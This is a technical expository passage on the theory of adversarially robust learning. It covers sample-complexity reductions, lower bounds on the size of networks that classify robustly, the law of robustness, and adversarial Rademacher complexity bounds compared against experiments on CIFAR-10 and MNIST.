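Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, show how to avoid robust minimisation when each perturbation set has at most $k$ points. Their algorithm adds every perturbation of every training example to the data and uses boosting to combine the results of an ordinary learner. It calls that learner on the order of $(\log n + \log k)^2$ times, and they prove that some tasks require at least on the order of $\log k$ calls. For the digital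 images in the previous section, which have up to $17^{784}$ altered versions each, $(\log k)^2$ is about 5 million. The algorithm would also have to list all those versions, so it isn't a practical way to avoid exact minimisation.

Robust learning can take a lot of computation even when it requires no additional examples. Montasser and colleagues cite a result by Sébastien Bubeck and others that, under plausible assumptions from complexity theory, some tasks are easy to learn without an adversary but computationally intractable to learn robustly.

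The comparison with ordinary learning also takes the worst distribution for each kind of learning separately. On a particular distribution, robust learning can need many more examples than ordinary learning. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues showed this in 2018 for data drawn from two Gaussian clouds in $d$ dimensions, where a constant number of examples is enough for low ordinary error but low robust error requires at least on the order of $\sqrt d/\log d$. This is consistent with the new theorems, because linear classifiers already need on the order of $d/\varepsilon$ examples for the worst distribution, even without an adversary.

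Finally, the theorems give no guarantee for a single adversarially trained network. Each voter can have a large robust error, as long as the voters don't share the same weak points. Hanneke and Shaeiri ask whether voting among adversarially trained networks would reduce robust overfitting, in which robust test error rises as training continues, but they report no experiments.

The vote is itself a kind of network, with the individual networks side by side and a few threshold neurons at the end. If it combined 66,000 networks of width 500, it would have 33 million neurons in each hidden layer. Hanneke and Shaeiri suggest that bagging may resemble overparameterisation, which means using far more parameters than are needed to fit the data, but they don't prove that the two are equivalent.

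## How large must a network be to classify robustly?

The sample sizes in the previous section are useful only if some network in the class makes few robust errors. A class of small networks may contain no such network, and VC upper bounds can prove this. If a task requires a class to produce more labellings of a fixed set of points than Sauer's lemma allows, the class can't do the task.

### A grid that defeats small networks

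Li, Jin and colleagues (2022) use this argument in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult* to show that robust classification can require a network whose size is exponential in the input dimension $d$. They place examples on a grid with $K$ values in each of the first $d-1$ coordinates, spaced $1/K$ apart, with $1/K > 2r$. The grid has $m = K^{d-1}$ positions, each with one example and an arbitrary label. The example's last coordinate is $1/2 + r$ if its label is $+1$ and $1/2 - r$ if its label is $-1$.

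Examples at different grid positions are more than $2r$ apart in the ℓ∞ norm, so a robust classifier exists. Without an adversary, a single neuron can classify the examples by checking whether the last coordinate is above $1/2$. But the adversary can move every example so that its last coordinate is exactly $1/2$, so a robust classifier must correctly label each resulting grid point.

For example, let $d = 2$, $K = 4$ and $r = 0.1$, and place the examples at $(0.25, 0.6)$, $(0.5, 0.4)$, $(0.75, 0.6)$ and $(1, 0.4)$, with labels $+1$, $-1$, $+1$ and $-1$. A robust classifier must output $+1$ at $(0.25, 0.5)$, $-1$ at $(0.5, 0.5)$, and so on, so its boundary must zigzag between these points.

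Now suppose that for each of the $2^m$ labellings, some ReLU network with at most $P$ parameters classifies all the examples robustly. Together, these networks shatter the $m$ points at height $1/2$. They may have different architectures, though, so Li and colleagues use a comparison argument. They build an enveloping network with about $P$ layers of $P$ neurons, which contains every network with at most $P$ parameters once we set the unused weights to zero. It has at most about $P^3$ parameters. Since the VC dimension of a ReLU network is at most of the order of its parameter count squared, $m$ is at most of order $P^6$, and so

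$$P \;\geq\; \text{order } K^{(d-1)/6}.$$

For images with 784 pixels and $r = 0.1$, we can take $K = 4$. Then $m$ is about $10^{471}$, and the network needs on the order of $10^{78}$ parameters.

The enveloping network is much larger than necessary, and counting architectures instead gives a better exponent. A network with at most $P$ connections has at most about $(2P)^{2P}$ possible graphs, which adds only about $2P\log_2(2P)$ to the logarithm of the growth function. The VC dimension of the class of all networks with at most $P$ parameters is therefore still at most of order $P^2$, so $P$ must be at least of order $K^{(d-1)/2}$. In the example, this raises the required number of parameters to about $10^{235}$. The exponent cannot be improved further using the VC dimension alone, because some very deep networks with $P$ parameters shatter on the order of $P^2$ points.

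The theorem also covers any other family of models whose VC dimension is polynomial in the number of parameters, such as sigmoid networks.

Li and colleagues stress that the data are linearly separable, but the separation is no larger than the adversary's reach. If we moved the examples to heights slightly above $1/2 + r$ and slightly below $1/2 - r$, the same single neuron would classify all of them robustly, whatever the labels. By the counting argument, small networks fail on almost all of the $2^m$ labellings, but these labellings are essentially random. The theorem proves that separation alone doesn't make robust classification easy, but not that the boundary between images of cats and dogs has to be that complicated.

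### Allowing some errors

Requiring a robust error of exactly zero is strict, so suppose instead that, for each labelling, some network must be robustly correct on only a share $1 - \alpha$ of the examples. The networks then no longer have to shatter the $m$ grid points, but they must still produce very many labellings of them.

For example, suppose the networks must fit every labelling of ten points with at most one error. Each labelling they produce is within one error of 11 labellings, namely itself and the ten that differ from it at one point. To cover all 1,024 labellings, the networks must therefore produce at least $1{,}024/11$, or 94 after rounding up. By Sauer's lemma, a class with VC-dimension $v = 2$ produces at most 56 labellings of ten points, so $v$ must be at least 3.

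In general, each labelling produced serves at most $\sum_{i \leq \alpha m}\binom{m}{i}$ others, including itself, so

$$\Pi_H(m) \;\geq\; \frac{2^m}{\sum_{i \leq \alpha m}\binom{m}{i}}.$$

For $\alpha = 0.1$, the right-hand side is at least $2^{0.53m}$, so $v$ is at least about $0.12\,m$ by Sauer's lemma. Even for $\alpha = 0.4$, which is barely better than guessing, $v$ must be at least about $0.003\,m$. So the required size stays exponential in $d$.

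Li and colleagues use this count for data on manifolds. For the grid, they instead count correctly labelled subsets containing half the points, which gives $v \geq m/20$ for $\alpha = 0.1$. They also extend the result to any distribution that gives every part of the data at least $\mu$ times its probability under the uniform distribution. For some labelling, every network smaller than the exponential bound then has robust error at least a constant times $\mu$.

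### Data on a low-dimensional manifold

An exponentially large network is also enough. Let $A$ and $B$ be the two classes, with every point of $A$ at a distance of at least $s$ from every point of $B$, and let $D_A(x)$ and $D_B(x)$ be the distances from $x$ to the classes. The function

$$f(x) = \frac{D_B(x) - D_A(x)}{D_A(x) + D_B(x)}$$

is $1$ on $A$ and $-1$ on $B$, and its slope is at most $2/s$. After a perturbation of size $r$, its value on an example from $A$ is still at least $1 - 2r/s$. A network that approximates $f$ with a smaller error than that makes no robust errors, and Li and colleagues show that about $(s/2 - r)^{-d}$ parameters are enough, up to smaller factors.

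Real images may occupy only a small part of the input space. Li and colleagues cite work that compresses MNIST digits to about ten numbers each. They therefore study data on a $k$-dimensional manifold, a curved surface inside the $d$-dimensional cube, with $k$ much smaller than $d$. By approximating $f$ only on the manifold, they reduce the exponent in the upper bound from $d$ to order $k\log d$. This bound requires that the manifold meet some smoothness conditions and that the adversary only move an input to another point of the manifold. The second condition is restrictive because a typical attack adds noise not found in real images, which moves the input off the manifold.

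The lower bound for manifolds uses a set of points on the manifold that are more than $s$ apart. For manifolds with non-negative Ricci curvature, there are enough such points to require a network with at least on the order of

$$\left(s\sqrt{d/k}\right)^{-k/2}$$

parameters. The labels are arbitrary here, and the data need not be linearly separable, so ordinary classification is just as hard.

If we take $d = 784$ and $k = 10$ and ignore constants, this lower bound is about 5,700 parameters for $s = 0.02$. For $r = 0.1$, $s has to be above 0.2, so the bound falls below 1. With $s = 0.02$, $r = 0.005$ and an exponent of exactly $k\log d$, the upper bound is about $10^{250}$. Li and colleagues describe both bounds as exponential in $k$, which is correct up to a factor of $\log d$ in the exponent, but for data like MNIST the bounds barely narrow down how large the network must be.

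### Fitting only the training set

Classifying $n$ training examples robustly takes a much smaller network. Li and colleagues prove that $O(nd)$ parameters are enough, up to logarithmic factors, if $r$ is less than a quarter of $s$, the smallest distance between differently labelled examples.

For ℓ∞ balls, we can simplify their construction and allow any $r < s/2$. For each positive example $x_i$, the network computes

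$$\psi_i(x) = \min\left\{1,\; \max\left\{0,\; \frac{s - r - \|x - x_i\|_\infty}{s - 2r}\right\}\right\}.$$

The function $\psi_i$ equals 1 throughout the ball around $x_i$. Any point in the ball around a negative example is at least $s - r$ from $x_i$, so $\psi_i$ is 0 there. The sign of $\sum_i \psi_i(x) - 1/2$ is therefore correct on every ball. The tournament from the third section computes each distance with at most about $12d$ parameters, so 60,000 examples with 784 pixels each need at most about 560 million parameters.

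That is large but finite, whereas the grid requires at least $10^{78}$ parameters even in the weaker published version. Li and colleagues conjecture that this difference explains why adversarially trained networks reach nearly perfect robust accuracy on their training data but do much worse on test data. The theorem is consistent with the conjecture but isn't strong evidence for it. The conjecture also requires real images to have robust boundaries about as complicated as those of a randomly labelled grid.

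### How wide must the network be?

A robust memoriser is a network that gives the right label to every point in a ball around each of $n$ examples. The construction above is very wide because it places all the functions $\psi_i$ side by side. A deep network can instead process the examples one after another. It carries the $d$ inputs forward through its layers and uses a few more neurons to compute distances and keep a running total.

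Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) prove in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that width $d + 6$ is enough for Euclidean balls of any radius $r$ below $s/2$. The depth is then of order $nd\log d$, and it increases as $r$ approaches $s/2$.

They also ask what a network can do if it is narrower than its input. Its first layer then has to compress the input into fewer than $d$ numbers, and the images of two balls may overlap even if the balls themselves don't. Egosi and colleagues prove a robust version of the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which gives a linear projection that keeps the balls apart if they are small enough. In the Euclidean norm, a network of width $w$, with $7 \leq w \leq d + 5$, can robustly memorise every dataset with

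$$\frac{r}{s} \;\leq\; \frac{1}{8\sqrt{ed}}\; n^{-2/(w-6)}.$$

Its depth is of order $nw\log w$. For 50,000 examples with 3,072 inputs and $r = s/10{,}000$, a width of 15 is enough.

Conversely, if $w < d$ and $r/s$ is larger than $2416\,n^{-2/w}$, then there is a dataset that no network of width $w$ can robustly memorise, however deep it is. At a fixed ratio $r/s$, the width therefore has to grow at least as fast as $\log n$. Ordinary memorisation doesn't require this, since networks of width 12 can fit any number of points if they are deep enough. The balls on which such networks are correct have to shrink as the number of points grows.

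The constant 2416 makes the second theorem weak at practical sizes. Since $r/s$ must be below $1/2$, the theorem applies only if $n^{2/w}$ exceeds 4832. For 50,000 examples, it rules out only widths of 1 and 2.

### Parameters and the size of the balls

Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, study how the number of parameters depends on the ratio

$$\rho = \frac{2r}{s},$$

which is the radius of the balls divided by half the distance between the closest differently labelled examples. At $\rho = 1$ the two closest balls touch. The table gives their bounds for Euclidean balls up to logarithmic factors. It leaves out a term of order $d$ for the weights that any network needs to read its inputs.

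| Ratio $\rho$ | Parameters that are enough | Parameters that some datasets require |
|---|---|---|
| up to $1/(5n\sqrt d)$ | $\sqrt n$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| up to $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | $n\,d^{1/4}\rho^{1/2}$ | $\sqrt n$ |
| above $1/(5\sqrt d)$ | $n\,d^2\rho^4$ | $\rho^2 d\min\{n,d\} + \sqrt n\,\min\{1/\sqrt{1-\rho^2},\,\sqrt d\}$ |

(In the middle row, the network may fail on an arbitrarily small part of each ball.)

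For very small balls, robust classification takes about $\sqrt n$ parameters, the same as ordinary memorisation. For larger balls, the upper and lower bounds are far apart. At $\rho = 1/2$ they differ by a factor of order $n$ when $d$ is at most $n$ and $d^2$ is at least $\sqrt n$. For large $\rho$, Kim and colleagues' upper bound of order $nd^2$ is higher than the $nd$ of Li and colleagues, partly because Kim and colleagues count every weight of a fully connected network, including those set to zero, while Li and colleagues count only the connections in use.

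The term $\rho^2 d\min\{n,d\}$ comes from a lower bound on the width of the first layer, which has a short proof. Take the origin with one label and the $d$ unit vectors $e_1, \dots, e_d$ with the other, so that $s = 1$ and $r = \rho/2$. A first layer with $w$ neurons only uses the projection $Q$ of the input onto a $w$-dimensional subspace. If the projected balls around $e_j$ and the origin overlapped, the network would give some pair of inputs with different labels the same output. So the length of $Qe_j$ must be at least $2r = \rho$. The squared lengths of $Qe_1, \dots, Qe_d$ add up to exactly $w$, and each is at least $\rho^2$. Therefore

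$$w \;\geq\; \rho^2 d.$$

Adding layers can't make up for a narrow first layer, because later layers can't recover the information that its projection removes. The same bound holds for ℓ∞ balls. On CIFAR-10, where $s$ is about $54/255$, $\rho$ is about 0.3 at $r = 8/255$. Some datasets with this ratio and 3,072 input dimensions need at least 270 neurons in the first layer. Kim and colleagues show that ℓ∞ balls can require $\min\{n-1, d\}$ first-layer neurons when $\rho$ is above $1/2$.

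The other term comes from the VC dimension. If their balls are large, one positive and one negative example can determine the labels of many points. To give $e_1, \dots, e_k$ the labels $y_1, \dots, y_k$, we place the positive example at $c = (y_1, \dots, y_k, 0, \dots, 0)$ and the negative one at $-c$. The two examples are $2\sqrt k$ apart, and each $e_j$ is $\sqrt{k-1}$ from the example with its label. So if $\rho$ is slightly above $\sqrt{1 - 1/k}$, each of the $k$ points lies in the ball with its label.

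With $n/2$ such pairs placed far apart, a class that can robustly memorise every dataset of $n$ examples shatters $kn/2$ points, so its VC-dimension $v$ is at least $kn/2$. Since $k$ can be about $1/(1-\rho^2)$, up to a maximum of $d$, and $v$ is at most of order $P^2$, the number of parameters $P$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{n/(1-\rho^2)}$. Li and colleagues had already given a lower bound of $\sqrt{nd}$ for large $\rho$. According to Kim and colleagues, this bound holds for $\rho \geq \sqrt{1 - 1/d}$, which is 0.9994 for 784 inputs.

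### The law of robustness

A robust memoriser can change steeply between the balls. It may need many more parameters if we require it to be smooth everywhere. Sébastien Bubeck and Mark Sellke proved in 2021 that a network with a moderate Lipschitz constant needs on the order of $nd$ parameters to fit $n$ noisy labels, and called this the universal law of robustness.

Let $\sigma^2$ be the noise level, the average variance of the label $y$ given the input $x$. No function can have an expected squared error below $\sigma^2$ on new data. Suppose that a function with Euclidean Lipschitz constant $\lambda$ has a mean squared error of at most $\sigma^2 - \beta$ on the training sample. The law says that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors,

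$$\lambda \;\geq\; \text{order } \beta\sqrt{\frac{nd}{P}}.$$

It requires three assumptions, as Peter (2026), in *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, sets out. The labels must be noisy, so that $\sigma^2 > 0$. The parameters must lie in a bounded set, and small changes in them must have a limited effect on the function. Finally, the inputs must satisfy isoperimetry: every function with Lipschitz constant $\lambda$ differs from its mean by more than $t$ with probability at most

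$$2\exp\left(-\frac{d\,t^2}{2c\lambda^2}\right)$$

for some constant $c$. Gaussian inputs with variance $1/d$ in each coordinate satisfy this with $c = 1$, and their length is close to 1.

The proof is a counting argument. A function that fits the sample better than the noise level must correlate with the noise by an amount of order $\beta$. Under isoperimetry, the values of a fixed smooth function vary by only about $\lambda/\sqrt d$, so it correlates this strongly with probability about $e^{-n\beta^2 d/\lambda^2}$. A class with $P$ bounded parameters contains about $e^P$ noticeably different functions, if we ignore logarithms. For at least one of them to reach this correlation, $P$ must be at least of order $n\beta^2d/\lambda^2$, and solving for $\lambda$ gives the law.

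*The Price of Robustness* (2026) notes that isoperimetry improves on Hoeffding's inequality only when $\lambda$ is below $\sqrt{d/c}$. Without isoperimetry, Yihan Wu and colleagues could prove only a lower bound on $\lambda$ of order $\beta\sqrt{n/P}$, for bounded inputs and polynomially bounded weights. Under this bound, the number of parameters needed for a smooth fit drops from $nd$ to $n$.

The law depends on a network's size only through $P$, not depth, but bounding the weights matters more in deeper networks. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks with unbounded weights that violate the law. *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (Shmalo, 2026) shows that two-layer networks need no bound on the weights if the activation is piecewise linear. The slope of a two-layer ReLU network changes abruptly at each neuron's hyperplane, by at most $2\lambda$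 if the function has Lipschitz constant $\lambda$. Very large weights must therefore either cancel or make the function steep. For inputs from a sphere or a Gaussian distribution, it follows that $\lambda$ is at least of order $\beta\sqrt{n/w}$, up to a logarithmic factor, so a smooth fit takes about one neuron per example. Shmalo also constructs a smooth network of width $2n$ that fits well-separated, high-dimensional data.

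For MNIST, $nd$ is 47 million, and for CIFAR-10 it is 154 million. These figures ignore constants, and the proven constants are too large for the law to be informative about real networks on such data. In Peter's version, the lower bound on $\lambda$ contains a factor of $1/512$. Even with $\beta = 1$ and $c = 1$, the bound exceeds 1 on CIFAR-10 only for models with fewer than about 150 parameters, and a single neuron with 3,072 inputs has more than that. Peter did not try to optimise the constants.

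Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites work in which random-feature models, which train only their last layer, are not robust however many parameters they have.

### From the law to robust generalisation

The law concerns the slope of a function that fits its training data, and does not directly address robust error on new data. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) studies the connection between slope and robust error, which Bubeck and Sellke had listed as an open problem. It uses squared loss and lets the adversary move an input by up to $r$ in the Euclidean norm.

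A perturbation of size at most $r$ changes the output of a $\lambda$-Lipschitz function by at most $\lambda r$. If the function's training loss is at most $\sigma^2 - \beta$, its robust training loss is therefore at most $(\sqrt{\sigma^2 - \beta} + \lambda r)^2$, while its robust test loss is at least $\sigma^2$. A function that fits noise thus has a robust generalisation gap if it is smooth enough for $\lambda r$ to be small. For example, if the labels are fair coin tosses, $+1$ or $-1$, then $\sigma^2 = 1$. When $\lambda = 1$ and $r = 0.1$, a function with training loss 0.25 has robust training loss at most 0.36 and robust test loss at least 1, so the gap is at least 0.64.

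A class can have such a gap only if its robust losses have a large enough Rademacher complexity. More and colleagues bound this complexity for the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant $\lambda$, and conclude that $\lambda$ must be at least of order $n^{1/d}$, as Wu and colleagues had found for the case without an adversary. For CIFAR-10, $n^{1/d}$ is 1.004.

They then repeat the analysis for functions with small robust loss on the data distribution, and get a bound that depends on $r$. For large $n$, it approaches

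$$\lambda \;\geq\; \frac{\sigma - \sqrt{\sigma^2 - \beta}}{r},$$

which is 5 in the coin-toss example. They attribute the change to looking at the class locally. But the dependence on $r$ comes from the inequality for the gap, which stops forcing a gap once $\lambda r$ reaches $\sigma - \sqrt{\sigma^2 - \beta}$, and both analyses use this inequality. Restricting the class doesn't help much either, since every function has a robust test loss of at least $\sigma^2$.

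The number of parameters doesn't appear in either bound, as More and colleagues acknowledge. The paper therefore doesn't show that a network needs $nd$ parameters for low robust error on new data.

### Large enough and small enough

The results in this section require large networks, whereas the VC guarantees from earlier sections require small ones, but they can both be right. A lower bound on size concerns whether a class contains a robust classifier for every labelling in some family, while a VC guarantee concerns whether $n$ examples are enough to trust the classifier that a learner picks from the class.

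The following table compares the two requirements for $n = 60{,}000$ and $d = 784$, without constants and logarithms.

| Aim | Condition | Value |
|---|---|---|
| VC guarantee of robust error 0.1 | $v \leq 0.1\,n$ | $v \leq 6{,}000$ |
| Robustly fit any labels, Euclidean balls with $\rho = 0.5$ | $P \geq \rho^2d^2$ | $P \geq 154{,}000$ |
| Fit noisy labels smoothly | $P \geq nd$ | $P \geq 47$ million |
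| Classify the worst grid robustly, $r = 0.1$ | $P \geq 4^{(d-1)/2}$ | $P \geq 10^{235}$ |

Since $v$ is roughly $PL\log P$ for networks that use their parameters efficiently, the first row allows fewer than 6,000 parameters, or about seven neurons with 784 inputs each. A network that small cannot achieve any of the other aims.

For noisy labels, more data doesn't close the gap between the size needed for a smooth fit, $nd$, and the size that the VC guarantee allows, which is at most $0.1\,n$. The needed size is at least 7,840 times the allowed size for every $n$. A better proof can't close the gap either, because a function that fits the training labels better than the noise level necessarily does worse on new data. No valid bound can therefore guarantee a small difference between training and test error for a class that contains such functions.

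A class that can fit every labelling of $n$ training points has VC dimension $v \geq n$, so the VC bound on the generalisation gap exceeds 1. If the labels are fair coin tosses, a classifier from this class can have zero training error while its error on new points is $1/2$.

On the grid, the ranges meet only when there are more examples than grid points, and by then learning is pointless. A class that reaches robust error 0.1 for every labelling has $v \geq 0.12\,m$, so the condition $v \leq 0.1\,n$ requires at least $1.2\,m$ examples.

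The ranges can meet much earlier if the task requires only one simple labelling. For example, if the examples in the grid are moved just beyond the adversary's reach, one neuron with 785 parameters classifies all of them robustly. Half-spaces in 784 dimensions have an adversarial VC dimension of 785, so 60,000 examples give a robust error of order $785/60{,}000$, or about 1.3%, before constants and logarithms.

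## Do the bounds describe trained networks?

For networks of ordinary size, the VC bounds are far too large to predict the robust generalisation gap. *Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* (journal version June 2026) gives measurements for VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network. Adversarial training made 200 passes through the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. The attacks used ℓ∞ perturbations with $r = 8/255$ and took 20 small gradient steps in training and 40 in testing.

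| Training method | Type of error | Training images | Test images | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | ordinary | 0% | 10.45% | 10.45% |
| Ordinary | robust | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Adversarial | ordinary | 0% | 26.34% | 26.34% |
| Adversarial | robust | 0.02% | 58.92% | 58.90% |

The network in the second row has a small gap but misclassifies every attacked image, whether or not the original was in its training set, so a small gap alone does not show that a network is robust.

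The usual CIFAR-10 version of VGG-19 has about 20 million weights and 300,000 neurons. By the polytope argument in the fifth section, its adversarial VC dimension is at most of order $P(U+d)$, or about 6 trillion. Ignoring constants, the bound on the robust gap is $\sqrt{v/n}$, or about 11,000, while the measured gap is 0.589. The bound for ordinary error, where $v$ is of order $PL\log P$, is smaller but still about 360.

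### What a bound on the architecture leaves out

A VC bound uses only the architecture and the number of examples, so it must hold for every data distribution, setting of the weights and training method. Its defenders can argue that no bound based on so little information could be much tighter. In the worst case from the first section, the labels a learner has seen don't help it predict the others.

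This reply is correct, but photographs are not a shattered set with random labels, so a useful prediction has to take into account the data, the weights or the training method.

*Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) shows how much the training method can matter, in a setting without an adversary. It studies matrix factorisations, networks that multiply their input by a series of matrices, with no activation function. Once the layers are wide enough, these networks can compute the same linear functions at every width and depth, so no bound on the class of functions can distinguish between them. But if the learner draws weights at random until they fit the training data, generalisation worsens with width until it is no better than chance, and improves with depth, approaching that of gradient descent.

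With an adversary, the radius and the length of training also matter. In *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025), ten learners with ten examples each train a shared logistic regression model on attacked data. The robust generalisation gap grows both with $r$ and with the number of training steps. The classifiers are half-spaces, whose adversarial VC dimension is $d+1$ for every radius, so the VC bound stays the same throughout. (The experiment measures the gap in logistic loss, which can grow even when the number of errors doesn't.)

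### Robust overfitting

In 2020, Leslie Rice, Eric Wong and Zico Kolter described robust overfitting, in which robust test error first falls and then rises during adversarial training, while robust training error keeps falling. They found that stopping training early gave about the same benefit as most of the improved training methods published by then.

*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) compares four perturbation radii on CIFAR-10, from $2/255$ to $8/255$. Robust overfitting is fairly mild at $2/255$ and more severe at the larger radii. The network before robust overfitting begins and the network at the end of training have the same architecture, so a VC bound can't be used to choose between them.

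*Adversarial Robustness of NTK Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2025 theoretical result by Fu and Wang that prolonged adversarial training reduces the robustness of networks so wide that training hardly changes any individual weight.

### Experiments that vary width and depth

For ordinary error, larger trained networks often don't have larger gaps, even though the VC bounds grow with network size. *Overfitting has a limitation* (2025) summarises experiments on double descent, in which the gap first grows with the size of the model, then shrinks, and finally becomes stable. Rice and colleagues also observed double descent under adversarial training, but concluded that it does not explain robust overfitting. Earlier, in 2018, Aleksander Madry and colleagues found that larger networks resisted attacks better, partly because small ones couldn't fit the attacked training data.

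*Concave Certificates* (Chu, 2026) varies width and depth separately. The basic network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected layers, with a width of 1,024. One experiment compares depths of 2, 4 and 6 at this width. Another compares widths at a depth of 4, including 512 and 1,024 (the paper prints 512 twice, so the third width is unclear). All networks train on 1,000 MNIST images with one-step attacks in the $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ or $\ell_\infty$ norm, with ten runs for each attack radius.

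Chu reports that the gap between training and test accuracy does not grow sharply with width or depth, but shows the results only as a graph. The VC bound, by contrast, triples between 2 and 6 layers at a fixed width, because $\sqrt v$ grows in proportion to $L$. The experiment settles little, because it uses a sixtieth of the MNIST training set, shallow networks, and one-step attacks, which miss many damaging perturbations. Chu also varied the input dimension $d$ and found a larger gap with 196 inputs than with 3,136, whereas the bounds that contain $d$ increase with it.

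The VGG experiments on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, include adversarially trained networks with 16 and 19 layers. With 10,000 training images, both reach 12% robust test accuracy. With 50,000, the 19-layer network reaches 21% and the 16-layer network 19%. The two-point difference may be chance, but there is no sign that the extra layers reduce robust accuracy.

*On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification* (2025) analyses a linear model with optimally tuned robust training. As the number of parameters grows, two of the paper's three error measures stay roughly constant and the third falls. More training data reduces all three.

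None of this contradicts the VC bounds, but it does not support using them to choose a network's width or depth.

### Adversarial Rademacher complexity

The main alternative is to bound the gap by the size of the weights that training has found. In 2018, Justin Khim and Po-Ling Loh, and independently Dong Yin and colleagues, extended Rademacher complexity to robust losses for this purpose. Let $\ell(h(z), y)$ be the loss of a network $h$ at the input $z$. Adversarial Rademacher complexity uses the largest loss in the ball around each example:

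$$\mathcal{R}_n^{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_\sigma \sup_{h \in H} \frac1n \sum_{i=1}^n \sigma_i \max_{z \in B_r(x_i)} \ell(h(z), y_i).$$

For losses between 0 and 1, the robust gap is at most twice this number plus a small term for the confidence level.

Without an adversary, theorists usually bound Rademacher complexity one layer at a time. The inputs are fixed, so for any setting of the earlier layers, the last layer receives a fixed list of vectors and takes weighted sums of each vector's entries. Let $M_j$ be the largest Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries) allowed for layer $j$'s weight matrix. Each ReLU layer $j$ then multiplies the complexity by at most $2M_j$.

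This argument fails when there is an adversary, because the worst perturbation depends on all the layers. Suppose the first layer outputs a number $z$, the last layer multiplies it by $c$, and the correct label is $+1$. The adversary lowers $z$ if $c$ is positive and raises it if $c$ is negative, so we can't fix the first layer's input before we know $c$. Several early papers avoided this problem by replacing the robust loss with something easier to analyse, but their results don't bound the robust gap.

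*Adversarial Rademacher Complexity of Deep Neural Networks* uses intermediate adversarial examples to solve this problem. Suppose, for one training example, that the first of two networks has the higher robust (worst-case) loss, 0.9, at the perturbed input $z$. The second network has a loss of 0.5 at $z$ and a robust loss of 0.6 at some other point. The robust losses differ by 0.3, which is less than the difference of 0.4 at $z$. The difference in robust loss can never exceed the difference at $z$, because the second network's robust loss can't be lower than its loss at $z$. So if two networks have similar losses at every point in the ball, their robust losses are also similar, wherever the adversary moves the input.

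The proof then places a fine grid over the allowed weights. Every network has a neighbour on the grid with nearly the same output at every possible input, and therefore with nearly the same robust loss. This reduces the problem to counting the grid points. For Euclidean balls, inputs of length at most $B$ and a fixed slope of the loss, the result is

$$\mathcal{R}_n^{\text{adv}} \;\leq\; \text{order}\;\; \frac{(B+r)\,w\sqrt{L\log L}\;\prod_{j=1}^L M_j}{\sqrt n}.$$

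Here $w$ is the size of the largest layer, including the input, so it is at least $d$. For ℓ∞ balls, we multiply by an additional $\sqrt d$, and $B$ is the largest absolute value of any input coordinate. For a multiclass classifier, we divide by the margin $\gamma$ that we require on the training set.

The factor $w\sqrt L$ is the square root of the number of parameters, $P$. It appears because the number of points in a $P$-dimensional grid grows as the $P$-th power of the number of points along each axis. The bound therefore still depends on the number of parameters, as a VC bound does, and is also multiplied by the norms.

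A corresponding lower bound contains $(B+r)\prod M_j/\sqrt n$ but neither $w$ nor $L$, so it is unclear how much of the explicit dependence on size is necessary. The lower bound applies to a specially chosen dataset and activation function, and to the networks' real-valued outputs rather than a loss between 0 and 1.

### Moving the norms into a logarithm

For a loss between 0 and 1, we can get a much smaller bound from the same grid. We derive it here, using a ramp loss that is 1 for misclassified inputs and falls to 0 at margin $\gamma$. For ℓ∞ balls, let

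$$\Lambda = \frac{\sqrt d\,(B+r)\prod_j M_j}{\gamma}.$$

By the published lemma, a grid that approximates every robust loss to within $\zeta$ needs at most $(6L\Lambda/\zeta)^P$ points. The published proof adds up the contributions of all grids, from the finest up to values of $\zeta$ as large as $\Lambda$, which puts the product of the norms in front of the bound. But two losses between 0 and 1 can't differ by more than 1, so we can stop at $\zeta = 1/2$. The standard integral (Dudley's) then gives, for $\Lambda \geq 1$,

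$$\mathcal{R}_n^{\text{adv}} \;\leq\; 6\sqrt{\frac{P\,\big(1 + \log(12L\Lambda)\big)}{n}}.$$

For VGG networks on CIFAR-10, the paper reports that the product of the norms divided by the margin exceeds $10^9$. Without constants, the published bound for VGG-19 is therefore more than 2 trillion, while the new bound is between 110 and 135 for any ratio from $10^9$ to $10^{15}$. The adversarial VC dimension gives a bound of 11,000, which lies between the two. With constants, the new bound on the robust gap is about 1,500, and it would fall below 1 only with about 100 billion images.

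The dependence on width and depth is familiar. If each $M_j$ grows at most polynomially with $w$, then $\log\Lambda$ is of order at most $L\log w$, apart from terms for $d$ and $1/\gamma$. With $P$ of order $Lw^2$, the bound requires a sample of order $L^2w^2$, up to logarithms, as in ordinary learning. The upper bound on the adversarial VC dimension was of order $L^2w^3$. The additional factor of $w$ disappears once we limit the norms and require a margin under attack on the training set. (We have to choose the limits before seeing the data, but allowing for a range of possible limits adds only a small term.)

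### Width inside the norms

Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging the Gap*, prove a bound that contains width and input dimension explicitly only in the logarithm $\log(dw)$. For each layer $j$, let $s_j$ limit the spectral norm, the most by which the matrix can stretch a vector, and let $a_j$ limit the sum of the absolute weights. With ReLU activations, the network term is, up to logarithms,

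$$\frac{\tilde B\,\prod_j s_j}{\gamma\sqrt n}\left(\sum_{j=1}^L \Big(\frac{a_j}{s_j}\Big)^{2/3}\right)^{3/2},$$

where $\tilde B$ is the largest Euclidean length of any altered input.

The main tool is Maurey's sparsification lemma, which approximates a matrix by an average of a few simple ones. If the absolute weights in a matrix add up to $a$, it is a weighted average of matrices that have a single non-zero entry, $a$ or $-a$. Averaging $k$ of these drawn at random gives an expected error of order at most $a/\sqrt k$ in the Frobenius norm. A $w \times w$ matrix has at most $(2w^2)^k$ possible averages, and the logarithm of this number depends only weakly on the width. Because the average is close to the matrix itself, it approximates the matrix's output on every input vector, including the one the adversary chooses. Xiao and colleagues call such a set of approximations a uniform cover and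 combine it with intermediate adversarial examples.

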